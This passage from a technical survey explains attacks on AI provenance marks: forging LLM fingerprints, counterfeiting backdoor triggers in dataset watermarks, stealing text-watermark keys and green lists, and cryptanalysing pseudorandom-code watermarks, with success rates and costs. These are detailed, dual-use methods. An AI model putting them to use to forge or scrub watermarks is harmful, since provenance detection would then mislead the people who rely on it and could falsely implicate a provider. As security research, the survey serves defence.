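*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner hashes the question together with all ten questions and the whole list, and the last byte of the hash selects the answer. The owner then trains the model to give these answers. Because each hash includes all ten questions, changing one question reassigns all ten answers.

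Without training the model, a forger has to find questions whose assigned answers happen to be the ones that the model already gives. With k questions and m possible answers, all of them match with probability (1/m)^k, which is 2^(−80) for ten questions and 256 answers. Russinovich and colleagues base their claim that forgery is infeasible on this figure. Their protocol, however, accepts a claim when only two of the ten answers match. In general, if the test requires τ matches, one attempt succeeds with probability

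P = Σ C(k, j) (1/m)^j (1 − 1/m)^(k−j), summed over j from τ to k,

and at least one of T attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^T.

Russinovich and colleagues found that a model without the fingerprint gives the assigned answer to fewer than one in 1,000 questions. The two-match rule therefore has a false positive rate of 4.48 × 10^(−5), or one in 22,000. A forger can raise this rate by asking questions that the model already answers with something from the list. Each answer then matches the assigned one with probability 1/256, and about one attempt in 1,500 succeeds. The forger doesn't have to query the model again for each attempt, because reordering the list changes every assignment but not the model's answers.

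This table shows how the forger's work grows if the test requires more matches:

| Matches required out of 10 | Average number of attempts | Time at a million attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | under 2 milliseconds |
| 4 | 21 million | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 16 days |
| 8 | 4 × 10^17 | 13,000 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 billion years |

If each of the ten fingerprints works 90% of the time, an honest owner gets at least six matches in 99.8% of tests on an untouched copy, so a rule that strict would rarely reject a true claim. The lenient rule helps when a thief has tampered with the output. When Russinovich and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, only two of the ten fingerprints remained. Planting more fingerprint questions would let the owner require more matches and still tolerate such tampering.

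The claimant presents the questions, the list of answers and the hash function, but a judge should fix the list and the hash function for everyone. The test checks only whether the model's reply begins with the assigned answer, so a forger who writes the list could fill it with openings of different lengths from the same common reply.

If two parties' fingerprints both pass, the party whose fingerprint works on the earliest public version of the model wins the dispute. This rule assumes that only fine-tuning can produce a passing fingerprint. But a forged fingerprint relies on the model's ordinary answers, so it may also pass on versions released before the owner added one.

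### Counterfeit watermarks in datasets

Some owners protect a dataset instead of a model. Before publishing it, they poison some of its images with a trigger and a chosen label, so that a model trained on the dataset learns the backdoor. To accuse a developer, the owner compares the suspect model's outputs on images with and without the trigger, and uses a statistical test to check whether the difference could be chance.

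In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) look at this from the side of the accused, who wants to muddy the evidence by producing a different trigger that works just as well. The accused has the dataset and the model, which is enough to proceed as follows:

1. Find the marked images in the dataset by looking for unusual high-frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10 this was 90.2% accurate for simple pixel patches and at least 99.1% for five other kinds of trigger.
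2. Show the marked images to the model to learn which label the owner chose.
3. Train a clean model on the rest of the dataset.
4. Train a small image generator, for 500 steps, to produce a new pattern that affects the accused model as the original does, leaves the clean model unaffected, and looks different.

The researchers tried this with six kinds of watermark, two datasets and two classifier architectures. In the statistical tests, the counterfeits did about as well as the originals and sometimes better. For a pixel patch on CIFAR-10, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 1.2 × 10^(−173) for the original and 1.1 × 10^(−173) for the counterfeit. For a faint line blended into ImageNet photographs, the counterfeit worked on 86.9% of images and the original on 81.0%. When the model returned only labels, the test detected neither the original line nor its counterfeit.

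Such tiny probabilities show that the model responds to the pattern, but not who designed it. Li and colleagues prove that a test based only on the model's responses cannot distinguish two patterns if the model responds to them alike. This is nearly true by definition, so the experiments matter more, because they show how easily an accused developer can find another pattern that gets the same response. That fits the earlier finding that a classifier trained on one trigger responds to a region of others.

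A counterfeit pattern might still be weak evidence in practice. The owner can point to a published dataset in which a tenth of the images carry the original pattern and none carry the accused developer's. The accused would need another dataset containing the counterfeit pattern and a believable account of when it was made. Li and colleagues point out, however, that most datasets are available through a web link, with no reliable record of when the owner added the watermark.

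### Committing to the key in advance

The designs differ in how they deal with a claimant who chooses the key late or tries many keys:

| Design | Must the key exist before the dispute? | What limits retries | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | No | Hashing, which gets harder as the threshold rises | The verifier, who sees the triggers and the key |
| ChainMarks | No | Running the model on each new seed | A third party, who sees the seed |
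| Chain and Hash | Not stated, but the earliest public model wins | Hashing, which is trivial at two matches | Nobody, as anyone can repeat the test |
| Dataset watermarks | No | Nothing | Whoever runs the test |
| MeMark and the 192-question fingerprint | Yes, by time stamp | The number of keys registered in advance | The time-stamping service |

The last row adds a dependable date to the sealed envelope from the scheme by Adi and colleagues. Before releasing the model, the owner hashes the key and sends the hash to a time-stamping service. Riaño and colleagues also include the owner's identity and a hash of the exact model file, so that nobody can later attach the key to another release. The time stamp prevents fitted keys, since a forger would have to commit to a key before seeing the model. Li and colleagues say that owners seldom use time stamps because of the cost and complexity, but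 the scheme by Hong and colleagues needs only one hash per release. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a time stamp.

A time stamp doesn't limit how many keys someone registers. If the test accepts one random key in a million, a forger who registers a million keys today has a 63% chance that at least one fits a given model released later, and need not reveal the others. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which studies networks that process graphs, proposes that claimants also commit in advance to the threshold and any rule for combining several keys. An independent auditor then runs the test exactly as registered, and names a winner only if exactly one side passes.

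The time stamp also doesn't stop a forger who prepares images that fool every classifier. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim that would identify all of them as stolen. A forger who could query these models freely might learn to evade them, so they also suggest that the judge limit the number of disputes or charge for them. Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers, but then many owners would have to involve the judge every time they release a model.

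Developers can partly protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% threshold for that scheme. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer.

A verifier could instead require both a time stamp and labels derived from a joint hash, as in ROSE. The forger could still craft images that fool every classifier, but would have to repeat the 2^R search until the hash gave them the right labels. At 80 bits or more, that search is infeasible, and registering many keys in advance would not shorten it.

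## Recovering the keys of text watermarks from their output

Someone who wants to fake a company's text watermark has to work out the company's key, or at least which words it makes more likely, usually from only the text that the company's model writes. They can't make up a key, as forgers in ownership disputes do, because the detector accepts only the company's own.

### Two ways to mark a text

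The green-list scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses the key and the last few tokens to choose a new green list for each token, then adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token. If lₖ is the model's score for token k, the new probability is

p(k) = exp(lₖ + δgₖ) / Σ exp(lⱼ + δgⱼ),

where g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones. With δ = 2, a green token gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over a red one. If the green tokens had half the probability before, they now have 88%. The effect is smaller where the model has a clear favourite. In tests with half the vocabulary green, texts of 200 tokens contained about 160 green ones on average, and the detector caught 98% of the texts with a threshold that flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked ones.

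*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to make the random choice of each token. In one version, the key is a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 (ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on) and a secret order of the vocabulary. To choose the t-th token, the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, in the secret order, with each stretch as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains ξₜ.

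Suppose the next word can be "grey" (50%), "overcast" (30%) or "windy" (20%), in that secret order. If ξₜ is 0.62, the software picks "overcast", which covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8. A random number between 0 and 1 falls in that range 30% of the time, so across all possible keys "overcast" is exactly as likely as it would be without a watermark.

In marked text, tokens late in the secret order tend to line up with large numbers in the sequence. The detector slides the text along the sequence to find the best match, then checks how often random sequences match the text as closely. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes the other version, in which every token in the vocabulary gets its own random number r at each step. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect this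 version in 35 tokens of text from two models, even after randomly altering 40% to 50% of the tokens.

With a fixed sequence, the same prompt would always get the same reply, so the software starts each reply at a random place in the sequence. If the sequence has 256 numbers, a prompt has at most 256 possible replies. Someone who sends the same prompt 20 times will more likely than not get two identical replies, which an unmarked model would almost never produce unless the replies were short. A longer sequence makes repeats rarer, but it also makes detection slower and a little weaker. Designs built on error-correcting codes, which the next section covers, aim to hide the mark across many replies.

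### Trying every key

To search for a green-list key directly, an attacker can collect marked text, rebuild the lists under each possible key, and look for the key that gives too many green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and three quarters of the tokens in the text are. Under a wrong key, each token is green with probability ½, like a coin toss. The chance that T tosses come up at least three quarters heads is at most 2^(−DT), where

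D = ¾ log₂(¾ / ½) + ¼ log₂(¼ / ½) ≈ 0.189.

Each token therefore gives about 0.19 bits of evidence about the key. Among 2^k keys, the expected number of wrong ones that fit the text is at most 2^(k − DT), which falls below 1 once T exceeds k/D. For a 64-bit key that takes about 340 tokens, or some 250 English words. Another 53 tokens make a false match a thousand times less likely. (The attacker should count each combination of context and next token only once, since repeats always get the same colour.)

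| Key length | Tokens that single out the key | Time to try every key at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 130 | 0.02 seconds |
| 32 bits | 170 | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 340 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 680 | 10^22 years |

A few pages of text contain enough information to identify even a 128-bit key, so a provider gains little by limiting how much text an attacker sees. The attack is prevented only when there are too many possible keys to search.

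Published watermarking code does not always have many possible keys. The official green-list software, whose guide is reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, has a default key of 15485863. That number fits in 24 bits and is the millionth prime, so an attacker might try it even without having read the code. The guide tells users to choose a different key before they deploy the watermark. If they choose another eight-digit number, an attacker has at most 100 million keys to try, which would take a tenth of a second at the speed in the table.

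A short random seed can also undermine a long key. Hugging Face's *LLM_watermarking / watermark.py*, a published implementation of a scheme that picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), hashes the key and the last few tokens into a single seed for an ordinary random number generator. An attacker who finds the seed for one context can reproduce the random numbers there without the key. If the generator uses only 32 bits of the seed, that takes at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) tries, however long the key is. Likewise, if a 256-number sequence in the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues comes from a generator with a 32-bit seed, there are only 2^32 possible sequences.

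Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic function such as AES or SHA-3 to turn the key into red and green token lists, so that a leaked seed would not reveal the key. According to Jovanović and colleagues, the variant that Kirchenbauer's group later recommended computes the seed by multiplying the key by two token hashes, so anyone who knew one seed could recover the key by division. But each seed in that variant decides the colour of only one token in one context, so an attacker can learn only about one bit about the seed from the text.

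### Counting words instead

Attackers rarely need the key, because they want the green and red lists, which they can infer from word counts. The simplest scheme, Unigram, uses one green list for all text. Suppose a word normally makes up one token in 1,000 and the model usually has many plausible next tokens. With δ = 2, the word appears about 18 times in 10,000 tokens if it is green and about twice if it is red. The attacker can identify its colour by comparing this count with the word's frequency in ordinary text, and a 128-bit key makes this no harder than a 24-bit one.

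When the green list depends on the previous token, the attacker has to count pairs of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating every list would take about that many tokens. They thought this conceivable, at least in part. With three tokens of context, the figure rises to 6 × 10^18. But a forger doesn't need every list, because common pairs make up much of any text and detection only requires an unusually high share of green tokens.

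### Watermark stealing in 2024

Jovanović and colleagues turned this kind of counting into an automatic attack. The attacker sends ordinary prompts to the watermarked model and has another model, such as a free one, answer the same prompts. For each token and context, the attacker divides the token's frequency in the marked replies by its frequency in the other replies. The score is

s = min(ratio, 2) / 2

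if the ratio is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. To forge text, the attacker has the free model write whatever they like and adds a bonus to each token in proportion to its score. To scrub text, they use a paraphrasing model and subtract the bonus instead.

The attack mainly targeted the recommended variant, which uses the last three tokens and the candidate for the next one. The seed depends only on the candidate and whichever of these four tokens has the smallest hash. Any particular run of three tokens seldom recurs, so the attack involves guessing which of the three helps determine the seed and using all the counts for that token, regardless of the tokens around it. Without this step, the share of successful forgeries fell from around 80% to below 50%.

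The attack used 30,000 replies of up to 800 tokens each. That is at most 24 million tokens, about a hundredth of the number needed for a full table of pairs. The replies would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 replies worked nearly as well. This table gives the results for a watermarked Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 texts without a watermark. A forgery counts as a success only if GPT-4 also rated the text at least 6.5 out of 10, and a paraphrase only if it kept the original meaning.

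| What determines the green list | Forgeries accepted | Paraphrases that escape | Paraphrases that escape, using the stolen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 79% | 11% | 94% |
| Previous token | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| One of the last three tokens or the candidate, plus the candidate | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| Sum of the last three tokens' hashes | 54% | 79% | 98% |

The scheme in the last row was the hardest to forge and the easiest to remove by plain paraphrase, because changing any one of three tokens changes the list. Stolen scores let an attacker both forge and remove the watermarks of the other three schemes. Forgeries also succeeded about as often when the text answered harmful requests that the watermarked model would have refused, so an attacker could make a company appear responsible for those answers.

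Kirchenbauer and colleagues had proposed defending against counting by keeping several keys and using a random one for each reply. If every word is green under half of the keys, the counts average out. Jovanović and colleagues still forged text from a service with several keys. Several keys can even make the watermark easier to remove, according to an AIhub article about research by Pang and colleagues, because an attacker who can get text written under many keys can average over them until the bias disappears.

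Extra keys also make detection harder. TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, randomly chooses between two keys for each token. The detector can't determine which key the software used, so it has to average the scores for both. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) merges any number of keys into a single virtual key without making detection harder. Some of the keys can be public, in which case secrecy depends on the others.

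### Sorting the vocabulary

The scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues leaves word probabilities unchanged, so an attacker learns little about it by counting words. However, it reuses the same secret numbers across replies. Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, exploit this reuse to recover both parts of the key, first the secret order of the vocabulary and then the number sequence.

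To learn the order, the attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose between two tokens, a and b, with equal probability. The token that comes first in the secret order covers the interval from 0 to ½, and the other covers the rest. The model always answers with the earlier token if ξ₁ is below ½ and with the later one if it is above. Because this rule is the same for every pair, the attacker can use merge sort, a standard sorting method, to choose the next pairs from the answers and put the whole list in order.

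The attacker can't tell whether the resulting list runs forwards or backwards, but this doesn't matter. Reynolds and colleagues prove that reversing the order and replacing every ξ with 1 − ξ gives a key that picks the same tokens, and that no other key does.

Once the order is known, each reply narrows down the numbers. If the reply contains "overcast" in the earlier example, ξₜ must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. If the t-th token of another reply puts ξₜ between 0.7 and 1, the two replies together put it between 0.7 and 0.8. The attacker keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each position. In one test, with 500 replies of 50 tokens, the remaining error hardly changed once the attacker knew at least 60% of the order. If every reply starts at the beginning of a 256-number sequence, 50-token replies reveal only the first 50 numbers, but that is enough to forge texts of the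 same length.

Reynolds and colleagues forged 100 texts of 50 tokens for each of four models. This table gives the detector's average p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would match the key at least as well as the forged one. Texts with a p-value below 0.05 count as watermarked, and unmarked texts averaged 0.5.

| Model | Genuine watermark | Forged, half the order known | Forged, a quarter known |
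|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| OPT 125M | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

A minority of failures raises these averages. The median was 0.0001, apparently the lowest value the test can return, in every case except Llama with a quarter of the order, where it was 0.0006. Half the order therefore works about as well as the real key.

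For most of the models, the forged texts were about as fluent as the genuine watermarked ones, but the watermarked texts were not very fluent themselves. On perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, unmarked Llama text scored 5, watermarked text 16 and forged text 27. For OPT, unmarked text scored 9 and watermarked text 132. A watermark that preserves the model's output distribution shouldn't raise perplexity this much, so the implementation or its settings probably differed from the original design.

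The number of queries is also unclear. Reynolds and colleagues put it at tens of thousands in one place and under 100 in another. If each query compares two tokens, neither number is enough to sort the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 2^433,000 possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number that remain, so the attacker needs more than 430,000 comparisons. Thirty thousand comparisons would sort about 3,000 tokens. That might be enough if they are the most common ones, since common tokens make up most of any text.

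The attack also needs the service to return the probabilities of the top tokens, which the attacker uses to calculate the intervals, and to begin every reply at the same place in the sequence. The watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues starts at a random place, so ξ for the first token would be below ½ in some replies and above it in others, and the comparisons would contradict one another. An attacker might get around this by asking for many comparisons in one reply, but Reynolds and colleagues did not test that.

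### What providers use now

When Jovanović and colleagues published their attack, they knew of no text service that used a watermark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta et al., 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now all watermark their models' text. Like the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, these watermarks do not change the model's token probabilities, but they derive their randomness from the preceding tokens instead of a stored sequence. Raschka (2026) explains that for Claude, the secret key and the preceding tokens set the random seed that decides between words such as "grey" and "overcast". An attacker therefore has no fixed sequence to recover, and the same seed seldom recurs when it depends on several preceding tokens.

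An attacker with enough access can still easily forge green-list watermarks. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under the same rules. Forgeries by DE-MARK passed the detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% both passed and met a minimum standard of quality. DE-MARK has to query the model with its own prompts and see the token scores, whereas the 2024 attack needs only collected text.

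Stealing a watermark's green lists may no longer be worth the effort if the goal is to remove the watermark. Li and colleagues found that asking a language model to rewrite the text often worked better than methods that first steal the lists, when the result had to read well. The 2024 attack looked so strong partly because the paraphraser it built on did poorly against long texts.

### Forgery against erasure

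Carmona and colleagues tested nine watermarks against an attacker who knows each design and chooses an attack to suit it. A forger studies marked text, notes which words the watermark favours in each context, and writes new text that uses those words more often. The detector flags 5% of unmarked texts, so a forgery rate of 5% means the forger has learned nothing. Erasure is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit removes. Each cell gives the result for OPT 1.3B, then Mistral 7B.

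| Watermark | What selects the favoured words | Forged | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 100%, 100% | 15%, 18% |
| KGW-1 (green list) | Previous token | 94%, 90% | 37%, 41% |
| SIR | Meaning of the text so far | 87%, 94% | 25%, 22% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 96%, 97% | 100%, not tested |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 97%, 99% | 100%, not tested |
| KGW-4 (green list) | Previous few tokens | 5%, 7% | 93%, 80% |
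| DiPmark | Previous few tokens | 9%, 8% | 91%, 92% |
| SynthID (Google) | Previous few tokens | 6%, 9% | 66%, 68% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33%, 56% | 53%, 60% |

When a context recurs often, the forger can learn its list, but a context that seldom recurs changes whenever someone rewords the text. The 5% for KGW-4 may be too favourable, because it comes from a forger with only 200 marked texts. Carmona and colleagues did not test KGW-4 against the 2024 attack, which forged at least 54% of texts against a green list with three tokens of context. They ran that attack on SynthID and DiPmark, with 5,000 to 12,000 texts, and it failed.

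KeyedLex, the paper's own design, changes the green list once per sentence. It assigns each sentence to one of four groups based on the shares of its words that are nouns, verbs, determiners and so on. "The cat sat on the mat" has the same shares as "A bird slept in the tree", so both fall into the same group. The group determines which of four secret green lists applies to the next sentence. A paraphrase changes a sentence's words far more often than its grammar, so the list often stays the same.

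The detector doesn't rely on that. It scores each sentence against all four lists, gives extra weight to the one that the previous sentence points to, and ignores the 40% of sentences with the lowest scores. This works because a sentence contains enough evidence to identify its list. By the earlier calculation, 20 tokens that are three quarters green give nearly 4 bits, and choosing among four lists takes 2. A single green token gives about 0.6 bits, far too little to choose among the 50,000 lists of KGW-1.

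Every extra list that a detector tries makes unmarked text look more like marked text. In *SimKey* (2025), which ties the key to the meaning of the context, an unmarked token's misfit averages 1 with one key and 1/k with the best of k keys. A detector can try four lists and still find the watermark, but trying thousands would hide it. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* instead keeps a long context but gives the hash fewer possible outputs. Different context tokens can then lead to the same list, so the list survives when an edit swaps one of them for another.

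Carmona and colleagues judge each watermark by the worse of its two scores, which ranks KeyedLex (53% and 60%) above SynthID (66% and 68%). But the two scores measure different things, and a forged text that the detector accepts can do more harm than a genuine one that it misses. A company mainly worried about false accusations would do better with SynthID, which was forged barely more often than expected by chance. SynthID also caught every unedited text from OPT 1.3B at a 1% false alarm rate, while KeyedLex caught 87.5%.

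Secret lists account for only part of KeyedLex's resistance. Even a forger given the true lists passed the detector just 56% of the time on OPT 1.3B, so one who wrote better sentences might pass well over 33% of the time with stolen lists. Stripping all punctuation also removed about half of KeyedLex's signal, because the detector could no longer locate the ends of sentences. Having the detector read the text in blocks of 20 tokens fixed that but raised the forgery rate from 30% to 54%.

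Carmona and colleagues used the released version of SynthID because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public. Outsiders can't check whether those versions use keys long enough to rule out enumeration, or how they turn the keys into seeds.

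## Breaking a watermark built on error-correcting codes

The attack by Reynolds and colleagues works because the software reuses one secret number sequence for every reply. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, avoid the repetition by generating a fresh random-looking string for each reply. All the strings share a hidden structure, which the owner can check for with a secret key even after someone has changed many of the words. Together they form a pseudorandom code, and each string is a codeword. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, then showed how to find parts of the secret key at the sizes that real texts and images allow. (They are a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse.)

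### A toy code

Suppose codewords are six bits long and the secret key consists of three rules, known as parity checks:

- bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an even number of 1s
- bits 2, 3 and 5 contain an even number of 1s
- bits 1, 3 and 6 contain an even number of 1s

The public key is a recipe for making strings that obey these rules. Choose three random bits a, b and c, and output

a, b, c, a + b, b + c, a + c,

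where 1 + 1 counts as 0. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 this gives 101110, which passes all three checks.

The recipe can also be written as a matrix G with one row for each bit of the codeword. Bit 4 is a + b, so row 4 is 110, and the six rows are 100, 010, 001, 110, 011 and 101. Each secret check corresponds to a set of rows that add up to zero, such as rows 1, 2 and 4: 100 + 010 + 110 = 000. Anyone who finds such a set in the public key has found part of the secret key. This is easy with six rows, but real codes have thousands, and each check involves only t of them, where t is the weight of the code.

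The full recipe for a codeword x is

x = Gs + e + z.

s holds the random bits (a, b and c in the toy code), e flips some of the bits at random, and z is a fixed random string that is part of both keys. Without the flips, anyone with enough codewords could work out the rules by linear algebra. Without z, a string of zeros would count as watermarked under every key.

The detector removes z and counts how many checks hold. About half of them hold for an unrelated string. If errors have flipped each bit of a codeword with probability ω, a check of weight t holds with probability

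½ + ½(1 − 2ω)^t.

This table gives the result for two error rates that Wang and colleagues measured in watermarked images (7.4%) and texts (20%) before anyone had tampered with them:

| Weight | 7.4% of bits wrong | 20% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 61% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 7 | 66% | 51% |
| 14 | 55% | 50% |

Christ and Gunn's detector reports a watermark when the fraction of its r parity checks that hold exceeds ½ + r^(−1/4), or about 59% for 16,000 checks. A check that involves few bits is more likely to still hold after the text is damaged, but an attacker also has fewer possible checks of that size to search through.

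### Putting a codeword into text and images

The watermark replaces the model's own randomness with the codeword. Suppose a model writes text one bit at a time and gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 at that position, the software writes a 1 with probability 60%, and if it has a 0, the software writes a 0. Half of all codeword bits are 1s, so a 1 still comes up 30% of the time, but the text tends to agree with the codeword.

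If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the text copies the codeword bit exactly, but if it gives 1 a 99% probability, the codeword bit has almost no effect. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so the software numbers the tokens in binary and picks each one bit by bit. To test a text for the watermark, the owner treats it as a damaged copy of a codeword.

Gunn, Zhao and Song built an image watermark on the same codes. Stable Diffusion starts each picture from 16,384 random numbers. Their watermark keeps the size of each number but takes its sign from the codeword. The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers and reads their signs.

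### What the proofs cover

Christ and Gunn prove that no efficient attacker can tell codewords from random strings, even when given many codewords and the public key. This makes watermarked text just as hard to tell from the model's ordinary output. The detector still works at any fixed error rate below one half if the code is long enough and the text is unpredictable enough.

Both promises rest on unproved but plausible assumptions. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that noisy strings Gs + e look random even to someone who knows G, if G is random. Here G isn't quite random because it hides the sparse checks, so Christ and Gunn offer two routes. The first adds the planted XOR assumption, that nobody can efficiently tell whether a large random-looking matrix hides a small set of rows that add up to zero. The second makes G so narrow that it is almost perfectly random despite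 the hidden checks, but requires a stronger form of LPN, one that holds even against an attacker who can take about 2^√n steps.

The proofs cover the case where the code length n grows without limit and the weight t grows in proportion to log n. They don't show how much work it takes to break a code with 16,384 bits and weight 3. Christ and Gunn point out that a constant weight isn't safe, because an attacker can try every set of t positions and test each one on collected codewords.

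### Searching for half a check at a time

An attacker who has the public key can find the secret key much faster than by trying every set of rows. In the toy code, there are 20 ways to choose three rows out of six. Instead of trying them all, the attacker adds each pair of rows from the first half, which gives 110, 011 and 101, and compares the sums with the rows in the second half. All three match, so six short strings are enough to reveal the whole secret key.

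The same method, known as a meet-in-the-middle search, works on a code with 1,000 rows and weight 4. There are about 4 × 10^10 sets of four rows to try. Wang and colleagues search in this way:

1. Split the rows into two halves of 500.
2. Add up every pair of rows in the first half and store the sums. There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 of them.
3. Do the same for the second half.
4. Sort both tables and look for a sum that appears in both. Two equal sums add up to zero, so the four rows behind them form a check.

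The tables cover 124,750², or about 1.6 × 10^10, sets of four rows after only about 250,000 additions. The schemes that Wang and colleagues attacked set the width of G to the logarithm of the number of possible checks, about 35 bits here. This makes the sums long enough that the search produces fewer than one accidental match on average.

The search finds only checks with two rows in each half, which is 38% of them. Someone looking for one particular check could reshuffle the rows and search again, needing fewer than three attempts on average. But an attacker needs only a few of the hundreds of checks the owner has hidden. If there are 990 checks, about 370 split evenly, so the attacker can keep a random 6,500 entries from each table and still expect to find one check.

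For an even weight, the cost is roughly

g · C(n/2, t/2) / √r′,

where g is the width of G and r′ is the number of checks that split evenly. This saves about as much as Grover's algorithm would, on an ordinary computer, but the tables take up memory. For the image scheme at weight 7, each would have about 60 billion entries.

Once the attacker has some checks, detecting the watermark is simple. They convert suspect texts or images into bits, as the owner would, and see whether the checks hold much more than half the time.

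### Weak keys

Some public keys make even this search unnecessary. The text scheme that Wang and colleagues analyse builds G by choosing the first 1% of its rows at random, making every other row the sum of t − 1 of those, and then shuffling all the rows. Christ and Gunn present this generator as a simplified variant of their main design because it makes one of their proofs easier to explain.

For a code of 131,072 bits, the first 1% is 1,311 rows. At weight 3, each of the remaining 130,000 or so rows is the sum of two of these, and only about 859,000 different sums are possible. By the birthday paradox, about 9,800 pairs of rows will be identical. At weight 4, there are 375 million possible sums and about 22 identical pairs, so a key with no identical pairs is still extremely unlikely. At weight 5, the chance of an identical pair falls to about 7%.

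If two rows of G are identical, the two corresponding bits of Gs are always equal. This creates a parity check of weight 2 that the owner didn't choose, and it survives errors better than the owner's own checks. After allowing for z, the two bits still agree 82% of the time when 10% of bits are wrong. Shuffling the rows doesn't hide the duplicates, and a program can find them in one pass through the key.

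As with the stock-phrase key earlier, the weakness comes from how the generator spreads its choices, which can't be seen from the number of possible keys. In a code of this length, there are about 2^48 ways to choose three positions for a check, but the generator gives each check only about 2^20 options.

The image scheme draws each new row from all the rows before it, so it produces fewer duplicates. About 99% of its keys are weak at weight 3, but only 0.4% are weak at weight 4. An attacker who doesn't need to target a particular owner can still check many public keys until they find a weak one.

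### Removing the watermark through its own noise

The third attack aims to remove the watermark. The encoder flips some bits at random, and an editor who also flips bits at random will sometimes undo those flips. If each flips 20% of the bits, only 32% end up wrong. An editor who knew which bits the encoder had flipped could make the same number of flips on other bits, leaving 40% wrong.

To find the encoder's flips, the attacker picks g positions at random. If none of them contains a flip, the g bits give enough equations to solve for s, and comparing Gs with the codeword reveals every flip. If the encoder flips a share ω of the bits, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ω)^g. Wang and colleagues put the total at (1 − ω)^(−g) · n³ steps, allowing n³ for the algebra in each attempt.

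That estimate seems too high. Solving g equations takes about g³ steps, and a few hundred more rows are enough to test the answer. For the text scheme at weight 3, this would lower the number of steps from 2^72 to about 2^38.

### How much security is left

This table gives Wang and colleagues' calculations of the two schemes' security in bits. "Claimed" is the number of possible checks a plain search would have to go through. The figure for the weak-key attack includes the work of searching through keys until one is weak.

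| Scheme and weight | Claimed | Meet in the middle | Weak keys | Noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Images, 4 | 51 | 28 | 31 | 53 |
| Images, 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |
| Text, 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text, 4 | 63 | 29 | 23 | 73 |
| Text, 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| Text, 10 | 148 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| Text, 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

A laptop can carry out an attack of 2^22 operations in a fraction of a second. The image scheme has less than 46 bits of security at every weight from 3 to 7. Gunn and colleagues mostly used weight 3 and suggested weight 7 when the watermark must be undetectable. They claimed only 39 bits at weight 3, so the result at weight 7, which is 45 bits instead of 86, is more surprising.

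All three attacks use the public key. Publishing it lets anyone add the watermark while only a regulator, say, can detect it. A company that marks only its own output could keep the key private, but at weight 3 that wouldn't help much. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that an attacker can try every set of three positions and see which ones show a pattern in watermarked images. For 16,384 positions there are about 7 × 10^11 sets, which take about 12 minutes to search at a billion sets a second. At an error rate of 7.4%, around 140 images are enough to pick out the real checks. At weight 7, the same search covers 2^86 sets, so keeping the key private protects the owner well.

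### Tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues built the text scheme on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, apparently its first implementation on a real language model, and the watermark hardly worked. The model's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, so each token takes 18 bits and a text of 1,024 tokens holds a codeword of 18,432 bits. Most of those bits are predictable and carry no information about the codeword.

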